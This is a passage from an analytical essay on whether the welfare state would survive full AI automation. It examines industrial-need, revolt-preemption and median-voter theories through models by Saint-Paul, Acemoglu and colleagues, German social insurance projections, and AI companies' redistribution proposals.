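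Child labor is a weaker precedent than it looks. Parents supported their own children, whom they loved, and a state that paid for schooling could expect trained workers about ten years later. After full automation, most of the people paying would be strangers, and they would get no trained workers in return. Pensioners are a better precedent, because nobody expects them to go back to work. But most pensioners worked for decades, and many taxpayers think of a pension as earned. A 25-year-old who has never had a job couldn't claim to have earned support.

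The larger problem is that Barnett and colleagues extend a trend whose cause may have changed. National income and the value of human labor mostly rose together, so researchers can't separate their effects using the historical record, just as they can't separate the effects of work, disorder and votes. Suppose that each tenfold rise in both income and the value of labor added 8 percentage points of GDP to social spending. If income contributed 6 of those points and the value of labor contributed 2, a tenfold rise in income combined with a tenfold fall in the value of labor would raise social spending by 4 points. If income contributed 2 and the value of labor 6, the same changes would lower it by 4 points.

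Wagner's mechanism is vulnerable in the same way. Households became more willing to pay taxes because their incomes were growing, but after full automation the new income would go first to whoever owns the machines. Aging is a more durable cause, since AI won't reverse it or restore the large families that used to support the old. But Lindert attributes the long rise in social spending to political voice as well as to aging and income growth, and on this account wealth and aging were never enough by themselves.

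Quadagno points out that after growth slowed in the 1970s, some theorists of industrialism began to treat an aging population as an obstacle to the welfare state, though they had earlier named it as a cause. By 1978 the tax rate needed to pay for old-age security had reached 18 percent in Germany and 25 percent in the Netherlands, according to *Conflict Crisis and the Future of Old Age Security*. But Wilensky found that the "welfare backlash" of those years was unrelated to the number of old people or to the level of spending and taxes, which gives the new view little support. Taxpayers can evidently tolerate supporting many people who don't work, at least when they expect to receive the same support later.

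Defenders of the trend can also say that earlier fears about technology proved unfounded. In 2003 Wilensky dismissed talk of a "high-tech society" by listing ten large American occupations that had grown since 1983, none of them high-tech. They included truck drivers, cleaners, cooks and nurses. His reply was fair while new technology left so much work for people to do, but full automation, by definition, would not.

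Still, some arithmetic favors the optimists. A hypothetical country spends 20 percent of GDP on social provision, all of which, for simplicity, supports one third of the population. GDP then rises tenfold, which Barnett and colleagues consider a very conservative estimate, and everyone comes to need support. With three times as many recipients and ten times as much income, the country could pay each person as much as before with only 6 percent of GDP.

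The welfare state could therefore lose more than two thirds of its share of the economy before anyone's benefit fell in real terms. People might still feel poor compared with the owners, and those who had once earned good wages would be worse off. But absolute poverty would spread in such a rich country only if its government were remarkably neglectful.

### Whether owners need customers

O'Connor's account implies that companies might stop needing workers but still need customers. If so, their owners might demand a basic income out of self-interest. Saint-Paul (2025) tests this idea with a model in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. Ordinary people have no political power in the model, so any redistribution has to serve the owners' interests.

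In the model, each person buys one unit of each good, in order from necessities to luxuries, until the money runs out. Anyone can make a good by an old, costly method, but for each good, one owner can mass-produce it more cheaply. Mass production requires a fixed staff of skilled workers, so it is profitable only when enough people buy the good.

AI then replaces the skilled staff. Their extra pay disappears, everyone is left with the same basic wage for unskilled work, and the middle class that used to buy goods higher up the ladder is gone. The makers of necessities do very well, because they keep all their customers and no longer have to pay skilled staff. Owners higher up the ladder lose their market.

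The government can tax profits at a rate $\tau$ and pay the money out equally as a basic income. Let $l$ be the basic wage, $c_O$ the cost of the old method, which also sets the price, and $c_N$ the cost of mass production. The number of goods that each person can afford is then

$$j^{*} = \frac{l}{c_O(1-\tau) + c_N\tau}$$

A higher tax makes the denominator of this fraction smaller, so people can buy more kinds of goods. This effect partly reinforces itself, because the extra spending makes new industries profitable, and the government can tax their profits too.

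Suppose the wage is 100, and each good sells for 2 and costs 1 to make. All figures are per member of the public.

| | No tax | Profit tax of one third |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | 0 | 20 |
| Goods each person can afford | 50 | 60 |
| After-tax profit of the owner of good 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| After-tax profit of the owner of good 60 | 0 | 0.67 |
| After-tax profit of all owners together | 50 | 40 |

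The owner of good 60 would choose exactly this tax, because people couldn't afford the product at any lower rate, and any higher rate would only reduce the profit.

Leicht answers the argument about customers by pointing out that someone has to pay the tax that funds them. This objection holds for owners as a group. In the example, owners pay 20 in tax, and people spend it on ten more goods. Those goods cost 10 in wages to make, so owners get back only 10 as profit. If machines did all the work, owners would get back the full 20 as revenue, but they would have given away the goods. Saint-Paul proves that the objection holds for the model in general, and concludes that redistribution benefits some owners but "harms them as a whole".

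Owners can therefore have a selfish reason to support a basic income only if their interests differ. The owner of good 60, for example, gains a whole market, while the other owners pay nearly all the tax. The outcome depends on how the owners decide among themselves. If one owner fairly high on the ladder can decide alone, the country gets both AI and a basic income, provided the state can collect enough tax. If it can't, that owner would rather block AI and keep the skilled middle class employed.

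If owners instead compete by offering money to politicians, politicians choose the policy that maximizes the owners' combined profits, which under AI is a tax of zero. The makers of necessities outbid everyone else. They would oppose AI only if they expected it to lead to heavy redistribution, for instance because of popular pressure.

Corporate lobbying looks more like the bidding contest than like rule by a single luxury producer, so the model gives little reason to expect business to campaign for a basic income. The model also assumes that people still earn a wage for unskilled work, which is why the makers of necessities can do without transfers. If labor became fully irrelevant, that wage would disappear, and even the makers of necessities would have no customers unless someone gave the public money to spend.

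Owners might not mind the loss of mass consumers for long. Drago and Laine expect them to trade land, energy and computing power with one another, and to pursue projects of their own, such as colonizing Mars. An owner who could switch to these activities wouldn't need mass consumers.

### What happens to insurance that wages pay for

Industrial-need theory assumes that growth creates both the need for support and the money to provide it. Where wages finance social insurance, automation could increase the need while reducing the revenue. In Germany, for example, social contributions have risen to 42.5 percent of pay after decades below 40, and a Berlin think tank expects them to approach 50 percent within ten years, according to *Merz battles to cut Germany's 1.35tn bill for welfare state*. Employers pay half, so every increase makes people more expensive to hire and gives firms another reason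 to automate. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Social Reforms in the AI Transformation*, put the system's shortfall for 2027 at over 50 billion euros, and expect AI to widen such gaps in the long term by shifting income from wages to capital.

*When Stabilizers Destabilize* (2026) models what would happen to Germany's existing system if AI replaced 10, 50 or 70 percent of white-collar work. Spending on unemployment would double even in the conservative estimates, and in the moderate scenarios it would take up more than 60 percent of the federal budget. Unemployment insurance normally steadies an economy, because it pays out in a slump and rebuilds its funds in the recovery. If the jobs never come back, spending stays high while contributions shrink, which the study calls "stabilizer inversion".

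A stripped-down example shows how fast the burden grows. Suppose that every jobless person receives 60 percent of the usual wage and that only people in work contribute. If $u$ is the share of the workforce without a job, the contribution rate must be

$$t = \frac{0.6\,u}{1-u}$$

Workers have to give up about 3 percent of their pay when unemployment is 5 percent, 20 percent when it is 25 percent, and 60 percent when it is 50 percent.

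The German scenarios are stress tests, not forecasts. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a projection by Germany's Institute for Employment Research that AI could reshape or eliminate 1.6 million of the country's roughly 46 million jobs over the next fifteen years. Carnegie also expects AI to take over parts of jobs before it eliminates them. Küsters and Kullas think the first sign will be fewer entry-level openings, a change that ordinary labor statistics tend to miss. They want a law that triggers a review of the system's finances whenever the wage share or the contribution base changes by more than a set amount.

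Parliament could also change the financing, and *When Stabilizers Destabilize* lists other sources of revenue among its remedies. Automation on this scale would presumably make Germany richer, mostly through higher profits, but parliament would have to pass a law to tax that gain. Industrial-need theory has never explained who passes such laws or why, a weakness Hage and Hanneman had already found in its account of the past.

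### What the theory predicts

If employers' need for workers sustained the welfare state, full automation would leave little welfare spending beyond what is needed to keep order. If wealth and aging sustained it, real benefits per person would hold steady or grow. The first forecast is too bleak as a general rule, because governments already spend large sums on pensioners. The second is too strong, because the historical trend doesn't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of useful labor.

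The employers' version predicts that cuts would hurt the young first. Schooling and children's health care take fifteen or twenty years to produce an economic return, so a government that cared only about that return would start cutting them as soon as it expected current pupils never to work. This could happen well before the last jobs disappeared, and sooner than in labor-power theory, where benefits fall only after unions and left parties have weakened. As in labor-power theory, workers whom machines couldn't yet replace would fare best.

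The wealth-and-aging version predicts spending that favors the old. Younger adults would gain only if governments came to treat them as early pensioners. Benefits could start rising within a few years of an economic boom, though countries like Germany might have to get through a funding crisis first.

If a country kept raising its spending on the health and education of people no employer wanted, and did so for a decade or two, that would be evidence against the employers' version. The wealth-and-aging version would be weakened if a country became much richer and older while the real value of its benefits fell. Researchers would have to measure benefits per recipient, because spending as a share of GDP could fall by two thirds without any cut in what people receive. They would also have to say in advance which need they mean, because otherwise they could explain any outcome by crediting wealth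 when benefits rise and blaming employers' indifference when they fall.

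## The theory that elites gave it to prevent revolt

In the nineteenth century, a small elite usually passed the laws that created the welfare state, and it could have refused. Preemption theory holds that landowners, employers and ministers agreed because they feared revolt, and gave up part of their income to avoid losing all of it. When Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said that his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

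According to this theory, elites might still support people whose work nobody needs, because people without jobs can riot. But that support would depend on the threat of revolt, which elites can also deal with in other ways.

### Why promises made under threat fail

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, quote Grey's speech and ask why elites gave people votes when they could have given them money. To answer this, they model a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority that doesn't. In most years the poor are too disorganized to revolt, but a slump or a lost war occasionally gives them the chance. A revolution would let them take over the country's capital, though the fighting would destroy some of it. To prevent one, the elite has to make peace at least as attractive to the poor as revolution, a condition known as the revolution constraint.

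Some invented numbers show why money alone can fail. Suppose that a poor person earns 50 a year, could expect 70 a year after a revolution, and would have 80 a year if the elite paid the highest transfers it could. Transfers of that size would easily keep the peace if they continued. But once the opening closes, the elite has no reason to go on paying, and the poor know it. Let $q$ be the chance of an opening in any given year, and suppose that people value income 10 percent less for each year they have to wait. All future years together then count nine times as much as the present one, so staying peaceful is worth

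$$80 + 9\,(50 + 30q) = 530 + 270q$$

while a revolution is worth 700. If openings come one year in five, peace is worth only 584, and the poor revolt even though the elite is paying as much as it can.

Economists call this a commitment problem. The elite would gain from making a binding promise but has no way to make one. Extending the vote makes the promise binding, because the poor majority then sets taxes in calm years too. Each poor person gets 80 every year, which is worth 800. The elite pays more than it would like but keeps its property. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining its economics prize for Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, cites the same problem as a reason harmful institutions last.

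The elite has less need to extend the vote when threats of revolt are frequent. If openings for revolt come four years in five, peace under elite rule is worth 746, and the elite can maintain it with year-by-year concessions without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got its welfare state under Bismarck without a real transfer of power, while Britain and France extended the vote.

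A legal entitlement is a weaker commitment. An elite that grants pensions by law can repeal the law, but repeal is public and hits everyone with a claim at once, which might set off the unrest the elite wanted to avoid. It can stop a discretionary payment without repealing anything. Property is probably harder to take back than either, and a farmer who owns a field doesn't have to rely on next year's budget. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared Communist-inspired unrest at the time, and neither country became democratic until much later.

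The model assumes that elites can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson grant that reform also came about because some members of the elite changed their values, some factions wanted new supporters, and the middle class pushed for its own influence. But they consider the threat of revolution the main reason the poor got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Grey's speech is good evidence of fear, but his reform left some 23 million people without a vote and created an electorate of only 813,000. A frightened elite may not have to satisfy everyone if it can win over the people most able to lead a revolt.

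### Relief that rises and falls with disorder

In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), the American scholars Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward described what happens when the poor get money without a commitment. They argued that welfare in the United States was cyclical. As Phenomenal World (2020) summarizes the argument, welfare expanded to deal with disorder during mass unemployment, then contracted while keeping the features needed to enforce work. In *Poor Relief and the Dramaturgy of Work*, Piven and Cloward (1993) attribute the contraction to employers' need for a motivated low-wage labor force, which becomes the main concern again once the danger of disorder has passed. The chapters of *Regulating the Poor* on the calm years from 1940 to 1960 describe how laws and administrators enforced low-wage work.

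Piven and Cloward (1966) also tried to apply the idea. In *The Weight of the Poor*, they proposed enrolling so many poor people in welfare that the resulting political crisis would lead to a law ending poverty.

According to Davey's *The fate of the placid poor*, researchers who tested the thesis concluded repeatedly that turmoil had helped the poor. Their opponents replied that governments respond to need, not demands. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a depression, when need and disorder rise together. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique of a later book by Piven and Cloward, questions whether protest caused one set of increases, because protest was apparently much less extensive at the time.

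Most poor Americans could vote in these years, but their relief still shrank when they weren't protesting. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the poor are a majority and can set taxes by themselves. Welfare recipients were a minority, so they could not enforce promises by voting. If AI left most people without an income from work, the poor would be a majority, as in the model, and their votes would count for more.

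If labor became irrelevant, the motive that Piven and Cloward give for contractions in relief would also disappear. Employers wouldn't need cheap workers, so nobody would gain from making relief meager or humiliating to push people into bad jobs, and the only remaining reason to cut it would be its cost.

### Automation, revolt and the owners' state

The model from 2000 leaves out the poor's need to coordinate and the elite's ability to repress a revolt, both of which matter for AI. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) adds them to an economy in which machines take over tasks one by one.

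Either capital or labor can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. With $K$ units of capital and $L$ workers, firms automate a fraction $K/(K+L)$ of all tasks. With 10 workers and 5 units of capital, machines do a third of the tasks and workers receive two thirds of national income. If capital grows to 90 units and the number of workers stays the same, machines do nine tenths of the tasks and workers receive a tenth of the income. Each worker earns the same wage in both cases, so all the growth has gone to the owners of capital.

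Workers then decide whether to revolt. A revolt succeeds only if enough of them join, and anyone who joins a failed one loses the wage for nothing. Nobody knows exactly how strong the regime is, and each worker has a slightly different impression of it. A worker who is just undecided has no idea how many others will join, and treats every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely. If revolting has no cost apart from the lost wage, the chance that the regime survives works out as

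$$P = \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{s_L}{s_K}$$

where $s_L$ and $s_K$ are the shares of income that go to labor and capital, and $\beta$ measures how attractive a successful revolt is. If $\beta$ is 2, the regime survives with a probability of 75 percent when labor gets 60 percent of income, and 12.5 percent when labor gets 20 percent.

Capital owners lose everything in a successful revolt. Each firm ignores this risk when it automates, because no single firm affects it much. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore imagine a state that acts for capital owners as a group and has three tools.

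The threat of revolt can limit automation. The owners' expected income is their share of output multiplied by their chance of keeping it. When their share rises, that chance falls in proportion, and the two effects cancel. If the owners have no other way to prevent revolt, they do best by maximizing total wages, as if they were running the economy for the workers. Rulers have sometimes acted on a similar concern. The Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly rewarded an engineer for a cheap way of moving columns but refused to use it, so that the poor could still earn their food.

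It can also redistribute by taxing income to pay for public services that workers would lose if they revolted. The model assumes that workers value these services at more than twice what they cost, which favors redistribution. If workers value them at three times the cost, the owners' preferred tax rate is 37.5 percent when labor gets 60 percent of income, and it rises to 50 percent as labor's share falls to zero.

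The state can instead use repression, which costs a fixed share of output and reduces the chance of a successful revolt to some low level, however unequal incomes are. Owners who no longer fear revolt want even more automation than the market would produce, accepting a smaller economy to get a larger share of it.

Automation and repression therefore reinforce each other. More automation requires larger transfers to keep the peace, but repression costs the same share of output as before, so it becomes relatively cheaper. Once the state represses, the owners have no reason to hold automation back. As capital accumulates, the outcome depends on how strong the threat of revolt is:

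| Threat of revolt | What the owners' state does |
|---|---|
| Weak | Redistributes permanently |
| Intermediate | Redistributes at first, then switches to repression when there is enough capital |
| Strong | Represses from the start |

When the state can choose repression, a stronger threat from the poor makes repression more likely, and the state redistributes mainly where a small amount is enough to prevent revolt. In older theories such as Piven and Cloward's, by contrast, the poor get more by being more threatening.

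The bias toward repression is very strong in the long run. In one of the paper's illustrations, the owners eventually choose repression even though it costs 65 percent of output. In the model, their capital eventually grows by 4 percent a year under repression, compared with 10 percent under redistribution, but they accept the slower growth because they are more likely to keep what they have. At full automation, redistribution takes half of their income and, in the cases that Acemoglu and colleagues analyze, still leaves some risk of revolt. Repression that nearly always works is therefore better for them whenever it costs less than about half of output. Few peacetime governments spend close to that much on soldiers and police. At realistic costs of repression, the owners in the model choose redistribution only if the threat of revolt is so weak that modest transfers remove it entirely.

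Creating new jobs for people doesn't change this comparison. Firms also ignore the risk of revolt when they invest in new labor-intensive tasks, so they invest too little. A state that corrects this still switches to repression at the same point. The one small exception to the trend toward full automation is that a redistributing state prefers to leave some work to people if tasks depend very heavily on one another, because wages then prevent revolt at a lower cost than transfers.

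### A worked example

Elites compare the cost of repression with the cost of the transfer needed to keep the peace. In this hypothetical example, repression costs 20 percent of output, and the transfer equals half the amount by which capital's share exceeds 50 percent.

| Capital's share of income | Transfer that keeps the peace | Cost of repression | Cheaper for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% of output | 20% of output | Transfer |
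| 80% | 15% | 20% | Transfer |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | Equal |
| 100% | 25% | 20% | Repression |

For most of this path, automation makes the welfare state larger. Transfers triple as capital's share rises from 60 to 80 percent, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the future was safe, even though the owners' interests are about to change. The point at which repression becomes cheaper than transfers also depends heavily on what repression costs. If it costs 10 percent of output, it becomes cheaper once capital's share passes 70 percent, but if it costs more than 25 percent, it never does.

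### When owners turn against elections

In an extension of the model, the country starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax the state can collect. The owners can accept the tax or pay for a coup and the repression that follows.

Suppose again that repression costs 20 percent of output and fails 5 percent of the time. The owners pay for it out of their own income, so it takes a smaller fraction of that income as their share of national income rises. If output stays the same, a coup pays off at a capital share of 40 percent only if democracy taxes the owners at more than 52.5 percent. The threshold falls to about 29 percent at a share of 80 percent, and to 24 percent at a share of 100 percent. Owners who tolerate a 35 percent tax today could therefore find democracy worth overthrowing once their share has grown, even if voters never raised the tax.

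Latin America has had many coups that specifically aimed to reduce redistribution, according to Acemoglu and Robinson in *Theory of Political Transitions*. But they point out in their paper on the franchise that people become harder to exclude once they have voting rights and parties. The new model also leaves out courts, trading partners and generals with ambitions of their own. Acemoglu and colleagues say they have yet to include lobbying, campaign contributions and other ways of capturing democracy. In a rich democracy, these seem likelier than a coup, because owners who can get their taxes cut legally have little reason to risk one.

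### Whether repression would really be cheaper

The conclusion depends on repression costing the same share of output however many people have lost out. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that any repressive state must maintain trained and willing security forces. But holding down a tenth of the population is surely easier than holding down nine tenths. In the worked example, the transfer rises by half a percentage point for each extra point of capital's share. If the cost of repression rose at the same rate, repression would never become cheaper than the transfer.

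AI would probably make repression cheaper. Much of the cost of repression is the pay of police and soldiers, who may also refuse orders, and machines that can do nearly all valuable work can presumably do most of theirs too. Acemoglu and colleagues say that cheaper repression through AI surveillance would strengthen their result, though they leave it out of their model. Repression is therefore quite likely to be cheap if labor becomes fully irrelevant. Before then, a government might have automated offices but human police, who would have relatives among the unemployed.

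The assumption that owners act together is weaker. Every owner benefits from social peace whether or not they help pay for it, so each would like the others to pay for both the transfers and the police. Their interests also differ, as Saint-Paul's model of owners with and without mass customers showed. A losing faction could seek allies among the unemployed majority, much as some nineteenth-century politicians extended the vote to gain supporters. A divided elite might therefore be better for ordinary people than a united one.

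Governments also combine repression and compensation more than the model allows. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves report that the Mexican state responded with repression when miners feared displacement, American authorities found new ways to compensate coal miners after the strikes of 1902 and 1943, and Brazil used both approaches in response to land protests in the 1990s.

### Whether abundance makes peace cheap

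In the model, revolt depends only on the ratio between owners' and workers' incomes, so workers become more rebellious as owners get richer, even if wages never fall. If people instead care about their own standard of living, a richer economy could satisfy them with a smaller share of output. Rulers with oil money have spent it to keep the public calm in roughly this way, as Saudi Arabia's rulers did in 2011.

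But growth may also make repression cheaper. Take the worked example at a capital share of 95 percent, where the transfer costs 22.5 percent of output and repression costs 20 percent, and let output grow tenfold. There are four possibilities:

| | Repression gets more expensive as the economy grows | Repression costs the same amount as before |
|---|---|---|
| People compare themselves with the owners | Transfer 22.5%, repression 20% | Transfer 22.5%, repression 2% |
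| People want a fixed standard of living | Transfer 2.25%, repression 20% | Transfer 2.25%, repression 2% |

Transfers are clearly cheaper than repression in only one of the four cases. In the bottom-right case, repression costs less by only a quarter of one percent of output, so owners with even a slight dislike of violence would choose transfers. Abundance makes a big difference if people judge their lives by what they have, but hardly any if they judge them by what the owners have.

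A third possibility is that people compare their lives with their own recent past. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, a theoretical paper by an independent researcher, argues that people join revolts only after a sharp break in living standards, and only until they get used to it. The length of this window is

$$k^{*} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the loss, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest loss that would still make people take part, and $\gamma$ is how fast they adapt. Research on happiness suggests that the pain of a loss halves in 1.4 to 3.1 years, which gives windows of about four to nine years. A government on this view could keep the peace by replacing most of people's lost wages for a decade and then letting benefits slip slowly behind.

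Ova also expects personalized media to make revolt harder. People in a city square can see the crowd and know that the others see it too. People with separate feeds may share a grievance without learning how many others would act on it. Both arguments suggest that the threat from unemployed people may be weaker and shorter than the pitchfork image implies. That makes redistribution more likely to survive in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but only at the low level needed to head off a weak threat.

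Ova also claims that elites redistribute exactly as far as the threat of revolution requires. The paper's own figures make this hard to believe. In 2019 the United States and Finland had almost the same inequality before taxes and transfers, with Gini scores of 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and transfers, the American score was 0.395 and the Finnish score was 0.273. It is implausible that Finns were that much closer to revolution. Differences in parties, unions and past elections are a far more plausible explanation, even if fear of revolt helped to start both welfare states.

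### What AI companies have offered

Technology executives talk openly about this theory. One hundred millionaires signed an open letter for the 2025 Davos summit that described the choice as "taxes or pitchforks". Acemoglu and colleagues quote the letter and say such fears have led many tech entrepreneurs to support a universal basic income or a universal dividend. They also quote a book in which Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska ask what the public should demand "for abandoning the threat of revolt". The book's answer includes shared civic rituals and the use of software in law enforcement.

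The AI companies have made more specific proposals. In October 2025 Anthropic floated sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power and a program to help workers adjust to automation, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a newsletter essay from May 2026. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and fast-response safety net programs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would cover every citizen, including people with no money in financial markets, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's paper also called for higher capital gains taxes on top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay, according to The Decoder.

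Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the most explicit account of his motives. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular. He justified it first on moral grounds, then told billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of the tax, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". He also thinks that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that its social contract may stop working without that need.

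The argument about the mob closely matches preemption theory, but the mob would be designing a tax, which suggests angry voters more than revolutionaries, so the argument could also support voting theory. Amodei's moral argument and the promise by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth fit preemption theory less well, though a cynic would say that giving money away also helps protect the rich.

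The timing also fits the theory poorly. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, elites concede nothing until a threat appears, but these offers came when unemployment was low and nobody was rioting. In one exception their paper allows, the elite may start redistributing early if inequality might later grow so large that even democracy couldn't prevent a revolution. People who expect AI to concentrate wealth on an unprecedented scale could reasonably see themselves in that position.

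A simpler explanation is that early offers cost the companies little. Fortune (2026) pointed out in January that Anthropic and most similar companies were still losing a lot of money, so a tax on their future profits would have cost them nothing that year. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By contrast, a proposed tax was "freaking out California billionaires" in January, according to Semafor's *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse*.

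*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the companies probably can't settle the matter in advance. It compares their plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't started, and argues that American social contracts came out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while sit-down strikes and populist movements threatened something more radical. The essay predicts that a real backlash will begin once unemployment rises by two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. When it appeared, AI was not yet among Americans' top 20 issues, though calls to halt data center construction were getting louder.

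Under this theory, the most important feature of an offer is whether it is binding. A promise to support a tax later is not binding, but a public wealth fund could be, depending on its design. If the government owns the shares and decides each year what to pay out, people still have to trust it to keep paying. If citizens own the shares and can vote them, the fund is more like Korean farmland, though it would still depend on courts to protect small owners against large ones.

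### How much, for whom and how soon

Preemption theory predicts that elites will give people just enough to prevent revolt, unless repression is cheaper. In an autocracy with automated police, that might be very little. In a democracy, the vote makes the promise of future benefits credible, so benefits should last as long as elections decide taxes. But owners may take control of elections once their share of income is large enough to make it worthwhile.

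If elites created welfare to prevent revolt, the money should go to people who can cause trouble. These are mostly young adults in large cities, especially those who have just lost good jobs and know how to organize. Children, disabled people, pensioners and the rural poor would come last. Existing welfare states spend very differently. Old-age pensions made up more than half of social benefits in the 18 democracies that DeViney studied, and old people seldom revolt. Fear of revolt may explain why some programs began, but it poorly explains where most of the money goes now.

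This theory predicts faster support than any theory based on unions or economic growth, perhaps within months of serious unrest. The support could also fade within a decade as people adapted or the police improved. Any voting rights, legal claims or property that people secured during the unrest would matter more than the size of the first payments. If spending on surveillance and policing rose along with capital's share of income, that would be an early warning that owners were choosing repression over concessions.

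The theory would be less credible if a government that could repress cheaply and reliably went twenty years without serious unrest and still raised the real benefits of people who could never threaten it. Acemoglu and colleagues' version would be less credible if capital's share of income rose far above today's level in several countries and redistribution grew with it, while repression did not. To run either test fairly, researchers would have to measure the threat beforehand, through riots, strikes and the loyalty of the police, because anyone can claim afterwards that the elite must have been afraid of something.

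## The theory that voters chose it

In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that only people who paid taxes should elect the assembly that sets them. Anyone else would be voting away other people's money and would "have every motive to be lavish and none to economise". Voting theory uses similar reasoning to explain the growth of the welfare state. Once poor people could vote, politicians who wanted to win had to offer them something, and social provision grew until the voters in the middle wanted no more of it. Strikes and riots may have helped people get the vote, but the theory explains the growth that followed by voting alone.

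This theory is the most hopeful of the four about a future without work, because people who earn nothing can still vote and would have more to gain from redistribution than ever. The forecast fails if elections stop deciding what governments do. Several scholars suspect that elections have had this power only because governments needed ordinary people to work and fight.

### The voter in the middle

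The economists Thomas Romer and Kevin Roberts built the standard model in the 1970s, and Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard used it in 1981 to show what rising inequality does. Lind (2005), in *Why is there so little redistribution?*, sets out a simple version. Everyone pays the same share of income, $t$, in tax, and the government pays the revenue out in equal amounts. Some money disappears on the way, because taxes discourage people from earning. Suppose that this waste equals $t^2/2$ of mean income. A voter with income $y$, in a country where the mean is $\bar{y}$, then ends up with

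$$(1-t)\,y + \left(t - \frac{t^2}{2}\right)\bar{y}$$

Raising the tax a little costs this voter $y$ for each unit of the increase and brings back $(1-t)\,\bar{y}$. The voter wants the tax to go up until the two are equal, which happens at

$$t = 1 - \frac{y}{\bar{y}}$$

People with above-average incomes want no tax. Among everyone else, the poorer people are, the higher the tax they want. The median voter, who is in the middle of the income ranking, gets the rate they want because the richer half would join them in rejecting anything higher and the poorer half would join them in rejecting anything lower.

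In every country with data, a few very high incomes raise mean income above the median. A median voter who earns 70 percent of the mean wants a tax of 30 percent, which gives everybody a transfer worth 25.5 percent of mean income. When only well-off people could vote, the median voter may have been richer than the average citizen and wanted no redistribution. Extending the vote to poorer people raised the winning tax rate.

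Most statistical tests have gone against the basic model, as Lind reports, so its exact figures deserve little trust. The model is still useful for seeing which changes raise provision and which lower it.

### What happens when wages disappear

Most people live on wages, while a small group owns most of the capital. If AI moves income from wages to capital, the median voter's income falls relative to the mean. If it falls to 10 percent of the mean, this voter wants a tax rate of 90 percent, and the transfer rises to 49.5 percent of mean income.

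Automation should also make taxes less wasteful. Governments keep taxes and benefits down partly because they fear that people will stop working, which matters much less when nobody needs the work. In The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias argues that rich countries already know how to tax and run a safety net. He says they are limited by real scarcity and the worry about discouraging work, and automation would ease both.

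On the other hand, taxes would fall mainly on capital, which can move abroad. If a tax rate of $t$ creates waste of $kt^2/2$, where $k$ measures how wasteful taxes are, the voter's preferred rate becomes $(1 - y/\bar{y})/k$, capped at 100 percent.

| | Median voter at 70% of the mean | Median voter at 10% of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes half as wasteful ($k = 0.5$) | Tax 60%, transfer 51% of mean income | Tax 100%, transfer 75% |
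| Basic model ($k = 1$) | Tax 30%, transfer 25.5% | Tax 90%, transfer 49.5% |
| Taxes twice as wasteful ($k = 2$) | Tax 15%, transfer 12.8% | Tax 45%, transfer 24.8% |

If capital flight made taxes twice as wasteful, a median voter who had lost most of their relative income would get a payment worth about the same share of mean income as in the basic model today. That payment would still be much larger in real terms if the economy had grown several times over.

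The order in which people lose their jobs matters too. Suppose five groups of equal size earn 20, 40, 70, 120 and 250, so the mean is 100 and the median is 70. Machines then replace some of these workers, and the wages they used to earn go to a few owners, so the mean stays at 100.

| Who loses their whole wage | Median voter's income | Tax the median voter wants |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 30% |
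| The two groups earning 20 and 40 | 70 | 30% |
| Only the group earning 120 | 40 | 60% |
| The three groups earning 20, 40 and 70 | 0 | 100% |

The poorest two fifths can lose everything without changing the result, because the median voter is still the same person with the same wage. Replacing one fifth of workers who earn above the median doubles the tax, because those people drop from the upper half of the ranking to the bottom. On this theory, AI would produce a political response much sooner if it replaced well-paid office workers first than if it replaced cleaners first.

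### Capital that can leave and capital that has to be built

Capital taxes may be very costly even at modest rates. Dorrell describes a study by International Monetary Fund researchers of a 15 percent tax on capital income in Britain. In the study, many households would gain, but the total income that households lost would be more than twice the revenue.

How easily AI companies could avoid such taxes has become less clear. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) expected the main assets to be digital know-how, which owners can use almost anywhere. But large AI models turned out to need enormous data centers. According to *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), this need has increased both investment in fixed assets and the technology sector's interest in capturing its regulators. A government can tax a data center that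 is already built and equipped, though the company may build the next one elsewhere. Owners who can't easily move their data centers also have a stronger reason to influence the government.

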